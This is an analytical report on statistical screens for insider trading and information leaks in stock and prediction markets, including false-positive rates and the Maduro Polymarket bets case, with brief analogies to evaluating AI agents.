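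A 5% threshold lets through up to 5% of unskilled accounts, so the 3.14% alone doesn't prove skill. When the researchers split the events at random into two parts, 44% of the accounts that passed on one part also passed on the other. This is better evidence of skill, because only about 5% would have passed again by luck. Gomez-Cram concludes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that this small minority, not the crowd, makes the market's prices accurate.

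A test that uses random directions to represent luck can pass an account that has no skill. For example, an account might buy at 90 cents in ten unrelated events, win every time and make 10 cents per contract. Only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of directions earns as much, so the p-value is about 0.001 and the account passes. But if the prices are accurate, an account with no skill wins all ten bets 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. It would also have a 35% chance of passing again on ten new events, so the 44% does not rule out this explanation. The problem mostly disappears over long histories that include some losses.

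A bigger limitation for detecting leaks is that "skilled" covers any reason for being right. Nechepurenko's examples include a sports bettor who reads injury news quickly, a weather modeller and a soldier with classified information. Sports markets make up about 35% of Polymarket's volume. The test also holds the time of every trade fixed, so it measures whether an account chose the right side but not whether it acted unusually early.

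The test also cannot detect an insider who trades once. An account with bets on k events has at most 2ᵏ combinations of directions, so its p-value cannot be lower than 1/2ᵏ. The minimum is 50% with one event, and an account needs at least five events to get below 5%. Three accounts that made well-timed bets on the capture of Venezuela's president therefore appear among the lucky winners.

Gomez-Cram and colleagues use a separate rule for such accounts. It flags an account that opened in the seven days before an event, bet only on that event, traded at least $1,000, made at least $1,000 in profit and stopped trading once the event was settled. It flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758. Nechepurenko lists several kinds of innocent trader that fit the same description: newcomers attracted by a big story, bots built for a single event, people collecting sign-up bonuses and people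 who open a new account each time for privacy.

The researchers also found that the flagged accounts' net buying strongly predicted the final outcomes. Nechepurenko takes this as evidence that the rule catches many real informed trades. The evidence is weak, because the rule flags only accounts that made a profit, and most of those had bet on what happened. It would be better to count the accounts that meet every other condition but lost at least $1,000. If there were several thousand of them, the 1,950 flagged accounts would look like the lucky members of a large group of one-time gamblers.

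### Traders who repeatedly act together

Company insiders can legally trade their company's shares at certain times, and in the US they must report each trade within two business days. In *Needles in a haystack*, Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025) used these reports to look for pairs of insiders who repeatedly trade at the same time. Their data cover about 71,000 insiders from 2014 to 2024. The method compares traders with each other, so it doesn't need news dates or profit data.

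For each of one insider's trades, the method finds the other insider's closest trade and gives it a weight of

w(d) = 1 − d/7 for gaps of up to seven days, and 0 for longer gaps,

where d is the gap in days. The score for the pair averages these weights over the first insider's trades, does the same over the second's, and takes the mean of the two averages. Suppose one insider sold on days 1 and 30, and another on days 3, 30 and 60. The first insider's trades have weights of 0.71 and 1, which average 0.86. The second's have weights of 0.71, 1 and 0, which average 0.57. The score is about 0.71. Purchases and sales get separate scores, which the method then combines according to how many of each there were.

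The method links two insiders if their score is above 0.8, each has reported at least eight trades, and their trades overlap in at least four different weeks. It found 7,007 links among 4,650 people.

Jaeger and colleagues compared this number with two kinds of artificial data. In the first, each insider made the real number of trades on random permitted days, which gave 19 links on average. On its own, this would suggest that almost none of the real links were coincidence. The second, a permutation test, kept the time of every trade but shuffled the traders' names within each company and period. If good results made everyone at a company sell in the same week, the shuffled data still contained that burst of sales. This version gave about 1,450 links, roughly a fifth of the real number.

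The shuffled baseline still doesn't rule out lawful habits as the cause of a high score. Two executives who sell on the first permitted day of every quarter would score high, and shuffling names would break up the pattern, so the test would flag them as coordinated. One cluster of 41 insiders includes 36 members of the same family, who may share an adviser.

The shuffle also can't test whether people who all trade on the same days are coordinating, because exchanging their names changes nothing. The largest group stayed at about 40 people in all 1,000 shuffles. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that these people are coordinating, but the test would have produced the same result even if they were not. Copies of one AI model working on the same task would cause a similar problem, since they may all act at the same step without any contact or leak.

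For validation, the researchers checked their 100 most unusual insiders against past legal cases. They describe the top-ranked insider as prosecuted, but that person was a defendant in a civil class action. One match is encouraging, but it is hard to say how encouraging without knowing how many matches 100 randomly chosen insiders would produce.

### Bets that should usually lose

The simplest screen compares how often a trader's bets win with how often the market price implies they should. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) defines a long shot as at least $2,500 bet within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, such bets should win at most 35% of the time. Of 66,425 long shots, 14% won overall, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% in markets about military action.

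If uninformed bettors win 35% of the time, the earlier formula gives (0.52 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 26%. So at least a quarter of the military long shots seem to have won for a reason the price does not explain. A few bettors could still have correctly predicted a surprise. There were also far fewer separate events than bets, so a handful of unexpected attacks could raise the win rate a great deal. Before the US strike on Iran in June 2025, for example, eight wallets placed winning long shots across three markets, and that single strike decided all of them.

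The collective also found that, in the 12 hours before military markets closed, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones in five of six two-hour periods. Part of this pattern would appear even without insiders, because a market on whether a strike will happen closes early if the strike happens, so every "yes" bet in the hours before an early close wins. The fair comparison is with 12-hour periods in which no strike happened. If long shots on "yes" are just as frequent in those periods, the winning bets before the strike reflect the usual rate of betting.

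The comparison between wallets is better designed. In election markets, where inside information is rare, 11% of wallets that bet on long shots won at least 90% of those bets. In markets that depend on a decision by a small group, such as a military command, 18% did. The election markets serve as a rough placebo test, and the comparison suggests that more than half of the wallets with such high win rates in the small-group markets would have achieved them without inside information.

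In August 2026 the Anti-Corruption Data Collective moved from studying markets to profiling individual wallets. Its *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) sorted 12,355 wallets and labelled 556 "Orcas", meaning wallets that bet on few topics and win at least three quarters of their long shots. The collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* counts 152 Orcas in military markets, with winnings of more than $8 million. It presents their average return of 132% as a further sign of inside information. However, someone who wins at least 75% of equal bets at 35 cents makes at least 114% on them, so the high return mostly follows from the definition of an Orca.

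More than half of the Orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account. This is better evidence, because account age is not part of the profile, though it would need to be compared with new accounts that lost. The collective also found that large traders and bots tended to buy after the Orcas, apparently copying them. A copier may trade profitably before the news using only the public record of trades.

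### What counts as normal

These screens use different baselines, and each has its own blind spot:

| Screen | Baseline | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous trading ratio (FCA) | The trader's own history | Insiders who regularly trade the share |
| Five-signal score (Mitts and Ofir) | Own history and other traders | Good forecasters and lucky winners |
| Random directions (Gomez-Cram and colleagues) | Chance | Insiders who trade once |
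| New-account rule (Gomez-Cram and colleagues) | None, only fixed thresholds | One-time gamblers who won |
| Network of insiders (Jaeger and colleagues) | Other insiders at the same company | Shared lawful habits |
| Long shots (Anti-Corruption Data Collective) | The market price | Events that surprised nearly everyone |

A trader's own history is the most specific baseline, but a newly opened account has none. An agent that starts a run with no memory of earlier ones is in a similar position. However, an evaluator can run the same agent again on the same task without the suspected information, which a regulator cannot do with a trader.

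Other traders are a good baseline only if they had the same public information, which depends on exactly when the news came out. The collective measures its final hours back from when Polymarket settled the market, and Mitts describes his timing signal as a bet close to the market's expiration. Settlement and expiration may both come well after the news.

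## Fixing the moment when a fact became public

An action is early only relative to the date a fact became public, and people often disagree about that date. A takeover may first appear as a newspaper rumour, then as a company statement and later as a signed agreement, with days or months in between. In the calendar-library example, the maintainers published their fix on 12 March. If a user had suggested the same change in a public comment on 2 March, an agent that made the change on 3 March could have read the comment.

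### Recorded dates are often late

Event studies usually take announcement dates from a commercial database. Mulherin and Simsir, in *Measuring Deal Premiums in Takeovers*, checked the dates of 2,329 US takeovers from 2000 to 2010 by searching the news for the year before each one. In 563 of them (24.1%), the public already had a reason to expect a bid, usually because the company had put itself up for sale, a newspaper had reported a rumour or an earlier bid had failed. The median gap between this first sign and the recorded announcement date was 92 days. The database has a separate field for the date of the first sign, which most researchers ignore, but it differed from the announcement date for only 219 deals. In those deals, the target's abnormal return averaged 18.6% in the 11 trading days around the first sign, compared with 13.8% around the recorded announcement.

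Setting the public date too late can create false signs of a leak or hide a real one. If a rumour falls inside the event window, people who bought after reading it look like insiders. If it falls in the estimation window, the price jump it causes makes the stock look more volatile, so a real leak just before the announcement is less likely to stand out. A rumour 92 days before the announcement would fall inside the estimation window that the FCA now uses.

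Recorded times of day are also unreliable. *Warp speed price moves* (2026), a study of company earnings announcements, found some release times missing from a commercial database because the companies had put no time on their documents. A few other times appeared to be wrong in two databases.

An analyst who is unsure of the date can widen the event window, but this makes the test much weaker. Brown and Warner (1985), in *Using Daily Stock Returns*, drew 250 random samples of 50 stocks, gave each stock a random event day and added 1% to its return on that day. The standard tests detected the added return in 76% to 80% of samples, about three times the rate with monthly data. The average return of 50 stocks varied by about 0.4% from day to day. If the analyst knew only that the event fell within an 11-day window, the variation over the whole window would be √11, or about 3.3, times as large,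 and the detection rate would fall below 20%.

### Measuring how much of the move came before the news

Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes a measure for prediction markets that makes this dependence on the date easy to see. The Information Leakage Score is the price move before the news divided by the total move from opening to resolution:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

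The final value is 1 if the market resolves "yes" and 0 if it resolves "no". If a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 cents just before the news and resolves "yes", the score is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, so half the move came before the news. A score near 0 means the price hardly moved before the news, and a negative score means it moved away from the final value. The score is misleading for markets that open close to certainty. One contract opened at 94 cents and reached 99.6 cents before the assumed date of the news, which gives a score of 0.93 for a move of less than six cents. Nechepurenko therefore excludes markets that open below 10 cents or above 90.

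*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) applies the score to a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. The contract opened on 18 March at 25 cents. News reports put a US special operation inside Iran on 3 April, and the contract resolved "yes" on 9 April. An earlier version of the method, which had no news dates, used the price one hour before resolution and gave a score of −0.331. Using the date from the news reports gives (0.335 − 0.250) / 0.750 = +0.113.

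The corrected score is itself fragile. The new date is midnight at the start of 3 April, and the news reports agreed on the time only to within 12 hours. Putting the published daily average prices into the same formula shows how much a few hours could matter:

| Assumed moment of the news | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 3 April | 33.5 cents | +0.113 |
| During 3 April (day's average) | 26 cents | +0.013 |
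| During 4 April (day's average) | 17 cents | −0.107 |
| 8 April, one hour before resolution | 0.2 cents | −0.331 |

The price collapsed after 3 April because traders doubted that the operation counted as US forces entering Iran. The operation became public on about 3 April, and the ruling that the contract would pay out became public on 9 April. The right date to use depends on whether the trader knew in advance about the operation or about the ruling.

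### From 12,708 markets to 12

Later work tried to apply the score on a large scale. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, a single-author preprint from a company's research department, started with markets on military action, company disclosures and regulatory decisions, where inside information is plausible. Most of them dropped out before they had a usable score:

| Markets remaining | Number |
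|---|---|
| Candidates with at least $50,000 of trading | 12,708 |
| Software could classify how the question resolves | 2,375 |
| Excluding deadlines that passed without the event | 1,151 |
| Event date found with enough confidence | 442 |
| Complete price history | 358 |
| Score computable | 88 |
| Score stable under small changes of the date | 12 |

Some of the first loss is harmless, since it removed matches of the video game Counter-Strike that the software had filed under military action because of the word "strike". The loss at the dating step is more worrying, because 709 of 1,151 markets had no date that the method could accept.

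Language models with web search supplied the dates. To check them, Nechepurenko had a model from a different company re-date 50 of the markets. It returned a usable date for 45, and the two models agreed on the exact day for 26 of these (57.8%), short of the 90% target. In ten of the other 19, the dates were more than a week apart. Agreement was 78.9% for military and corporate events, which tend to happen on a definite day, but 35.7% for formal proceedings such as Senate confirmations and lawsuits, which have several stages that could count as the event. Agreement can also overstate accuracy, since both models may make the same mistake.

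The final drop from 88 to 12 may overstate the problem. A score failed the stability check if it changed sign or moved by more than 0.3 across versions calculated for 30 minutes, 2 hours, 6 hours and 24 hours. In the Iran case, each version measures only the price movement within that period before the event, rather than recalculating the full score with the date moved by that amount. If the larger study used the same versions, as its description suggests, a score would fail when the price climbed for weeks and then stood still for the last half hour, even though moving the date by half an hour would change nothing. A score that changed from +0.02 to −0.02 would also fail, although both values mean that almost nothing leaked.

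Even so, the method has barely been tested on known cases. Nechepurenko also ran it on 32 markets from eight publicly reported episodes of suspected insider trading. It produced a score for only one, a market on the approval of Bitcoin funds, and that score (0.012) failed the stability check. The most common obstacle was wording such as "strike", "custody" or "out as Supreme Leader", which could refer to several events on different days. The market-by-market list shows 20 such cases, although the paper's summary gives 14. The Iran contract was also excluded, because the larger study did not identify its date with enough confidence.

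### Prices that fall while nothing happens

Even when the date is exactly right, the score is misleading for contracts on whether an event will happen by a deadline. Each day that passes without the event leaves less time for it, so the price should drift down. If the event then happens late in the period, the price just before it will be below the opening price, and the score will be negative even though traders did nothing wrong.

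The remedy is to compare the price with what ordinary waiting would have produced. Nechepurenko assumes that an event that has not happened yet is equally likely to happen on any remaining day. With a daily rate λ, opening time t₀ and deadline D, the expected price at time t is

expected price = opening price × (1 − e^(−λ(D − t))) / (1 − e^(−λ(D − t₀))).

The corrected score replaces the opening price with this expected price in the top half of the fraction:

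corrected score = (price just before the event − expected price) / (final value − opening price).

Suppose a contract opens at 50 cents with 30 days to go. A 50% chance over 30 days gives λ = 0.0231. After 20 days without the event, the expected price is 20.6 cents. If the event happens then and nobody knew in advance, the original score is (0.206 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −0.59, while the corrected score is 0. If insider buying had held the price at 40 cents, the original score would be −0.20, which suggests no leak, and the corrected score would be +0.39.

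For the Iran contract, the rate Nechepurenko estimated for recent markets (0.042 a day) gives an expected price of about 21 cents at the start of 3 April. This raises the score from 0.113 to about 0.17. Nechepurenko used a slightly different curve and got 0.156. Anyone repeating the correction should use the formula above, because the short version in the later paper gives an expected price of zero when the market opens.

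Before the correction, the median score was negative in all six groups of markets in the large study, which could suggest that traders were consistently wrong. The correction changed this for some of the groups since late 2024:

| Markets since November 2024 | Number | Median score | Corrected median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proceedings | 22 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Military and corporate events | 19 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
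| Scheduled announcements | 14 | −0.80 | −0.84 |

Ordinary waiting accounts for nearly all of the negative median for formal proceedings and less than half of it for military and corporate events. The correction lowers the median for scheduled announcements, which is odd because it can only raise the score of a market that resolved "yes". Either the group includes markets that resolved "no" or the calculation contains an error. The correction also makes little sense for these markets, since a decision scheduled for Wednesday is no less likely because Monday has passed.

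### Rules for choosing a date

An investigator should first identify the secret that may have leaked, because the operation in Iran and the ruling on the contract have different dates. Before looking at any trades or agent actions, the investigator should write down what counts as making that secret public and which sources to consult, in what order. An analyst who chose the date for the Iran contract after seeing the prices could have reported either a small leak or a price that moved the wrong way. It helps if the person who sets the date never sees the actions.

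For accusations against individuals, the safest choice is the earliest date the fact was plausibly public. A date that is too late turns people who reacted to the news into suspects. Nechepurenko found this in a market on whether newly released files about Jeffrey Epstein would name a particular politician. The original method put the news at 24 hours before resolution, on 22 December 2025, but the relevant photographs had come out on 18 December. Of 15 wallets that seemed to have traded early, eight had made their first trade after the photographs were public. Correcting the date hardly changed the market's score, from 0.553 to 0.570, so a stable score does not guarantee a correct list of suspects. The score was also not good evidence of a leak, because one wallet made 92.6% of the "yes" purchases before the release. That wallet had traded in more than 5,100 markets since 2022, which looks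 more like a professional trader than an insider.

If the first rumour came from a leak, using the earliest date will make anyone who traded on the same leak after the rumour appeared look innocent. For takeovers, Mulherin and Simsir instead recommend measuring returns over a long window that covers both the first sign and the official announcement. That suits their purpose of measuring shareholders' total gains, but it would not suit a leak test, because the long window mixes purchases made before the rumour with lawful reactions to it.

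The dating rule also has to suit the cases used as a placebo test. In a pilot study, Nechepurenko assumed that the news broke 24 hours before each market resolved. The study compared 725 markets on political, corporate and regulatory events with a placebo group of 683 others, mostly on sports, where leaks should be rarer. The placebo group had positive scores more often. Nechepurenko attributes this to the assumed dates, because a football match ends at about the time its market resolves, while an election result may have been public for days. This makes the comparison unfair but doesn't fully explain the result. If the assumed date fell after the real news, the public reaction would be counted as a leak, which should have raised the political scores.

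If several dates are defensible, the investigator should run the test on each and report the range of scores. A case whose score changes from clearly positive to clearly negative depending on the date should be discarded as undecided, which does not clear the people involved. The number of discarded cases also matters, because the 12 markets that remained in the large study cannot show how common leaks were among the other 12,696.

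## From alert to proven case: the false-positive record

Even with the right date, a timing test produces only an alert. To turn it into a proven case, investigators must establish who traded, what they knew and how they learned it, and they drop most alerts before getting that far. Regulators and banks have done this for decades, so their figures are a useful guide to how often timing alerts are wrong. The figures are easy to misread, though, because for most alerts, nobody knows whether the suspicion was correct.

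### How an alert becomes a referral

In the US, much of this work falls to FINRA, a private body that supervises brokers and monitors trading on behalf of the exchanges. According to FINRA's *Insider Trading* (2018), more than 15,000 different stocks, options and bonds trade every day. Two managers of its detection programme, Sam Draddy and Karen Braine, describe an investigation in FINRA's *Insider Trading Detection* (2024). It goes roughly as follows:

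1. Software scans all trading for unusual activity before news that moved a price.
2. Investigators narrow the trades around the news, which can number in the millions, to the most suspicious accounts.
3. They gather background on the account holders and ask the companies and banks involved who knew about the news in advance.
4. They look for a connection between a trader and one of those people, using social media and how close together people live, among other things.
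5. If the trading still looks suspicious, they send a report of 10 to 30 pages to the authority with jurisdiction, usually the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the FBI or the Justice Department.

The whole process takes six to eight months. Only the first step is a timing test in the sense used here. FINRA's SONAR system, for instance, detects abnormal prices and trading and matches them with company filings, as Patel and Putniņš (2021) explain in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*

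Searching for a connection to someone who knew does more than any other step to separate innocent traders from guilty ones. In the invented Marlow Pumps example, the finance director's brother and the dentist both bought shares before the takeover, and their timing looked the same, but only the brother has an obvious link to someone who knew. The search can also mislead, because in a small town the finance director may well be one of the dentist's patients.

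A search for insiders can also fail when the insider trades in a different company. Braine describes an executive, Matthew Panuwat, who knew that another firm was about to buy his employer. He bought options in a similar company, whose share price rose when the deal became public, and made more than $100,000. A search limited to people connected with the company whose options he bought could easily have missed him.

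Proof often comes from what people say after investigators ask questions. The SEC alleged that Tyler Loudon overheard his wife, a lawyer at BP, discussing a takeover, bought 46,000 shares in the target and made $1.76 million. When FINRA asked BP about her role in the deal, she questioned him and he confessed to her. FINRA also asked J.P. Morgan about trades by the father of Sean Stewart, one of its managing directors. Stewart said his father had decided to invest on his own, then moved to another firm and passed on information about three more deals. A friend of his father had placed the later trades and eventually recorded their conversations for the government. Stewart went to prison.

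FINRA made more than 450 insider trading referrals in 2023. It conducts hundreds of investigations a year with about 65 staff, who also cover front running (trading ahead of a client's order). Draddy and Braine did not say how many alerts there were, so these figures do not show what share of alerts led to referrals.

Patel and Putniņš put SEC prosecutions for insider trading at about 50 a year, or one for every nine referrals at the 2023 rate. This ratio is rough because the two numbers come from different years, several referrals may concern one scheme, some referrals go to other authorities, and some SEC cases begin with a tip. It also does not mean that eight in nine referrals were mistaken, because an agency with limited staff may drop a case that it believes but would struggle to prove.

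### One report for every 12,000 alerts

Banks and brokers also run their own surveillance. In the UK and the EU, they must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report when they have reasonable grounds to suspect market abuse, which includes insider dealing and price manipulation. NICE Actimize's *Winning the Compliance Battle on Multiple Fronts* (2020) cites a 2019 survey of 17 institutions by the accounting firm PwC. The institutions generated about 40 million alerts on trades and communications, and one alert in 12,000 led to a report. That is about 3,300 reports, or roughly 200 per institution. NICE Actimize sells surveillance software and has an interest in making existing systems look bad.

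The "actual false positive rate of 99.99%" given by NICE Actimize is the share of alerts that did not lead to a report. It is not a false-positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of innocent transactions that did not trigger an alert. The same article describes a firm with 200,000 transactions a day and just over 700 alerts. If each alert concerns a different transaction, the software flags about 0.35% of transactions, and its false-positive rate cannot be much higher than that.

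This count also doesn't measure the share of alerts that were false, because an analyst can close an alert without proving that the trader was innocent. The trader may have had inside information and left no evidence of it, or the analyst may have accepted a plausible lie. If FINRA had accepted Sean Stewart's explanation and closed the file, the count would have recorded his father's trades as a false alarm. A report to the regulator doesn't prove guilt either, because a firm needs only a reasonable suspicion to file one.

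The share of alerts that were real could therefore lie anywhere in a wide range:

| Assumption | Real alerts out of 40 million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the reports are correct and no other alert is real | about 1,700 | 0.004% |
| All the reports are correct and no other alert is real | about 3,300 | 0.008% |
| Half of the reports are correct, and so is 1 in 1,000 of the other alerts | about 41,700 | 0.10% |

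These assumptions are invented, but the survey figures fit all of them equally well, even though the last share is 25 times the first. Under the last row's assumption, analysts closed about 24 real alerts for every one they reported. Checking whether they did would require a second team to reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts, which is slow and expensive. The 40 million alerts also cover kinds of abuse other than insider trading, and one scheme can set off many alerts.

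The statistic is a much better guide to the workload. At 700 alerts a day, one report per 12,000 alerts means a report about every 17 working days. If an analyst needed ten minutes per alert, each report would take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Analysts under that pressure will probably dismiss some real cases.

### Why rare misconduct produces mostly false alerts

Most alerts would be false even if the software were very good. Suppose it checks a million cases, each covering one account's trading before one announcement, and inside information played a part in 100 of them. If the software catches 80% of the real cases and flags 1% of the innocent ones, it raises 80 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.8% of its alerts are correct.

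| Change | Real cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| The software catches every real case | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| It flags 0.1% of innocent cases instead of 1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Investigators also require a close connection to an insider | 56 | 100 | 36% |
| They accept a loose connection | 56 | 1,000 | 5% |

Catching more of the guilty cases hardly helps, because there are so few of them. For half of the alerts to be real, the software would have to flag no more than about one innocent case in 12,500, which would be difficult for any test based on timing alone.

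The last two rows show why investigators look for a connection. Both assume they find one in 70% of real cases. If a close connection, such as a family tie, turns up by coincidence in 1% of innocent cases, it is 70 times as common in real cases, and precision rises from 0.8% to 36%. If investigators also count people who went to the same university or live in the same district, coincidences might turn up in 10% of innocent cases, and precision reaches only 5%. The calculation assumes that the connection is independent of the trading pattern. But friends and relatives of a company's managers are more likely than other people to buy its shares for innocent reasons, so the true gain is smaller.

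Thresholds that suit one period can fail in another. NICE Actimize notes that a daily price swing of 3% might be excessive in ordinary times but was low during the turbulence of early 2020. If turbulence doubles the share of innocent cases that the software flags, precision falls by almost half, even though the traders are just as honest as before. A longer look-back period catches insiders who bought early but also flags more innocent trades.

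### Estimating the cases nobody found

The opposite error is harder to count, because an undetected insider leaves no entry in anyone's records. Patel and Putniņš tried to estimate the number from the cases that did reach court. They collected every US insider trading case filed by the SEC or the Justice Department from 2000 to 2017 and kept those about takeovers or quarterly earnings, which make up roughly 70% of the total. The estimates below include their 95% confidence intervals:

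| | Mergers and acquisitions | Quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecuted cases, 1996–2016 | 365 | 88 |
| Share of announcements with insider trading | 19.8% (16.2–22.8%) | 5.1% (3.1–8.9%) |
| Share of that insider trading prosecuted | 13.8% (12.0–15.8%) | 14.3% (11.1–16.6%) |

By these estimates, insiders traded before about one in five mergers and one in twenty earnings announcements, and authorities prosecuted about one in seven cases.

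The method is called detection-controlled estimation. It treats each announcement as having a probability V that someone traded on inside information, and a probability D that the authorities detected and prosecuted the trading if it happened. The records show only whether there was a prosecution, so

probability of a prosecution = V × D.

If prosecutions follow 2% of takeovers, V could be 20% and D 10%, or V could be 5% and D 40%. The method separates V from D by using variables that should affect only one of them. More advisers on a deal mean more people who could leak it, which should raise V. A bigger budget for the regulator should raise D without affecting V, because insiders probably do not follow the budget closely enough to change their behaviour.

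These variables are of limited help in separating V from the probability of detection. Suppose a bigger budget raises the prosecution rate from 2% to 3%. Detection has become one and a half times as likely, but it could have risen from 10% to 15% with V at 20%, or from 40% to 60% with V at 5%. Unless the data include cases where detection was nearly certain, the choice between these depends on the curve researchers assume for each probability. The confidence intervals account for random variation in the sample but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong.

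Patel and Putniņš also assume that unusual trading before the announcement affects detection but not the decision to trade, because an insider decides before the full pattern of prices and volumes is visible. They are right about the decision, but insider buying also causes unusual trading, so announcements preceded by a lot of unusual trading probably involve more insider trading as well as more detection. They also treat every prosecution as correct, and count a case that the authorities found but did not pursue as undetected.

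The earnings estimate is hard to reconcile with the number of prosecutions. If the 88 prosecutions were 14.3% of cases, insiders traded before about 620 earnings announcements in 21 years. But a market with 4,000 listed companies has 16,000 earnings announcements a year, and 5.1% of those is about 800. The gap may arise because the researchers, to save computing time, fitted the model to samples in which 10% of the announcements had led to a prosecution, far more than in reality. The same check on mergers implies about 13,400 deals over the period, or 640 a year, which is plausible. The estimate of one merger in five is therefore more credible than the estimate of one earnings announcement in twenty, though both are much less certain than their intervals suggest.

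Other evidence on takeovers is compatible with the merger figure. Patel and Putniņš cite a 2019 study by Augustin and colleagues that found unusual options trading before 25% of mergers, and the FCA's price test gives an excess of about 35% for UK takeovers in 2025. Both figures include cases where people bought because of rumours or good guesses.

The prosecuted cases are also unrepresentative. On announcement day, the abnormal return averaged 27.8% for mergers with a prosecution and 15.9% for the rest. Insiders may prefer the most valuable secrets, or regulators may be more likely to notice trades based on them. If regulators mostly catch insiders whose buying moves the price, insider trading will seem to move prices a lot even if it usually doesn't. The average return of 3% that Meulbroek found on days with insider trading came from enforcement cases, so it may be too high. Similarly,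 a detector trained or tested only on proven cases will look better at finding misconduct than it is.

If the merger estimate is roughly right, a test for whether anyone traded on a leak starts from a high base rate. If a test catches 60% of leaked announcements and flags 10% of clean ones, 60% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 20% for mergers, compared with 24% at a base rate of 5% for earnings. Identifying the responsible account is much harder, because thousands of innocent people may have traded before the same announcement.

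### The Maduro bets

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Within days, reporters and blockchain analysts noticed a new Polymarket account that had bet about $32,000 on Maduro losing power by the end of the month and made more than $400,000. An NPR report carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH gave the account's original name as "Burdensome-Mix" and concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the trader was lucky or had inside information.

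The analytics firm Lookonchain singled out the account and two others, according to Asianet Newsable's *3 Polymarket Wallets Profit $630K Before Nicolás Maduro's Arrest* (2026). Blockchain News reports that the three accounts made profits of $409,900, $145,600 and $75,000, and that they had bet only on Venezuela.

In April, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army special forces soldier who they say helped plan and carry out the raid. The charges, set out in the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, include theft of government information, commodities fraud and wire fraud. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, also sued him. According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), neither agency had alleged insider trading on a prediction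 market before.

The charged trades are the ones people first noticed. The CFTC's announcement, republished by Mondo Visione, identifies Van Dyke's account as Burdensome-Mix, and the $409,881 profit in the criminal case matches the largest profit among the three accounts Lookonchain flagged. The Justice Department describes only one account, so the charges leave the suspicion about the other two unresolved.

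The sequence below combines the prosecutors' allegations with the bet times in Wealth Professional's *A trader's US$410,000 Maduro bet win puts prediction markets on insider-trading watch*:

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8 December 2025 | Van Dyke starts work on the operation |
| 26 December | He opens the Polymarket account |
| 27 December | First of 13 bets |
| 2 January 2026, 9:58 pm | Last bet, at about 8 cents |
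| 2 January, 10:46 pm | President Trump orders the raid |
| 3 January, about 1:00 am | Explosions in Caracas |
| 3 January, 8:41 am | The account starts to cash out |
| 6 January | Van Dyke asks Polymarket to delete the account |

Even official dates need checking. In its announcement, the Justice Department says the bets continued "through the evening of Jan. 26", more than three weeks after the raid. This is almost certainly a mistake for 2 January, when the CFTC says the purchases ended.

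The last bet came 48 minutes before the order, so the bettor could not have known that the order had been given. If the bettor had secret information, it was that a plan existed and was nearly ready. That information was valuable when the bet was priced at 8 cents, but Trump could still have postponed the raid into February, which would have left the account with nothing.

Luck is a less likely explanation here than for most winning bets, but the number of bets, 13, does not make it implausible. All 13 depended on US action against Venezuela in January, so they amount to little more than one bet. The account bought about 436,000 shares in the main contract for roughly $32,000, or about 7 cents each. If the price was accurate, a gambler with no information would have won about 7% of the time.

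The bettor may have learned of the raid through a leak. Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* learned of the raid shortly before it was due to begin and held back their reports to protect the troops. The gambling consultant Dustin Gouker, quoted in Axios' *$30,000 Maduro bet sparks debate over insider trading in prediction markets*, said it defied belief that the bettor had no inside information, but added that someone outside the government could have used the leak.

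The leak could explain the bets on the evening of 2 January, when more than half of the money went in. It does not explain why someone opened an account on 26 December and started betting the next day, unless the plan had leaked earlier too. A person who heard about the raid from a newsroom would also have had information that the public lacked, so a leak would not be an innocent explanation for the timing.

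Van Dyke's lawyers have suggested an innocent explanation for the bets. Without conceding that he placed them, they say the information was already public, as Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports. A careful reader of the news could have expected an attack and been right, even though most traders with the same news evidently did not expect one, since the price was only 8 cents.

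If the allegation about his role is true, it is far stronger evidence than the timing. Suppose 500 people knew of the plan. If the account's owner were just a lucky member of the US adult population, the chance that he was one of the 500 would be about 1 in 500,000. Even if people involved in the operation were a hundred times as likely as other adults to bet on Venezuela, it would be about 1 in 5,000. This calculation works because the suspicion started with the account and led to a person. If investigators had started with the 500 and checked whether any of them had ever bet on Venezuela, finding one would be much less surprising. His role would show only that he had access to the information, not that he used it, although it is hard to believe that someone who knew about the raid would ignore that knowledge when betting on it.

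An early attempt to infer the trader's intentions from the blockchain seems to have been mistaken. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told NPR that the account was cashing out through several US exchanges, which suggested that its owner was not trying to hide. Prosecutors allege that Van Dyke sent most of the money to a foreign cryptocurrency vault and that, when he asked Polymarket to delete the account, he falsely said he had lost access to his email address.

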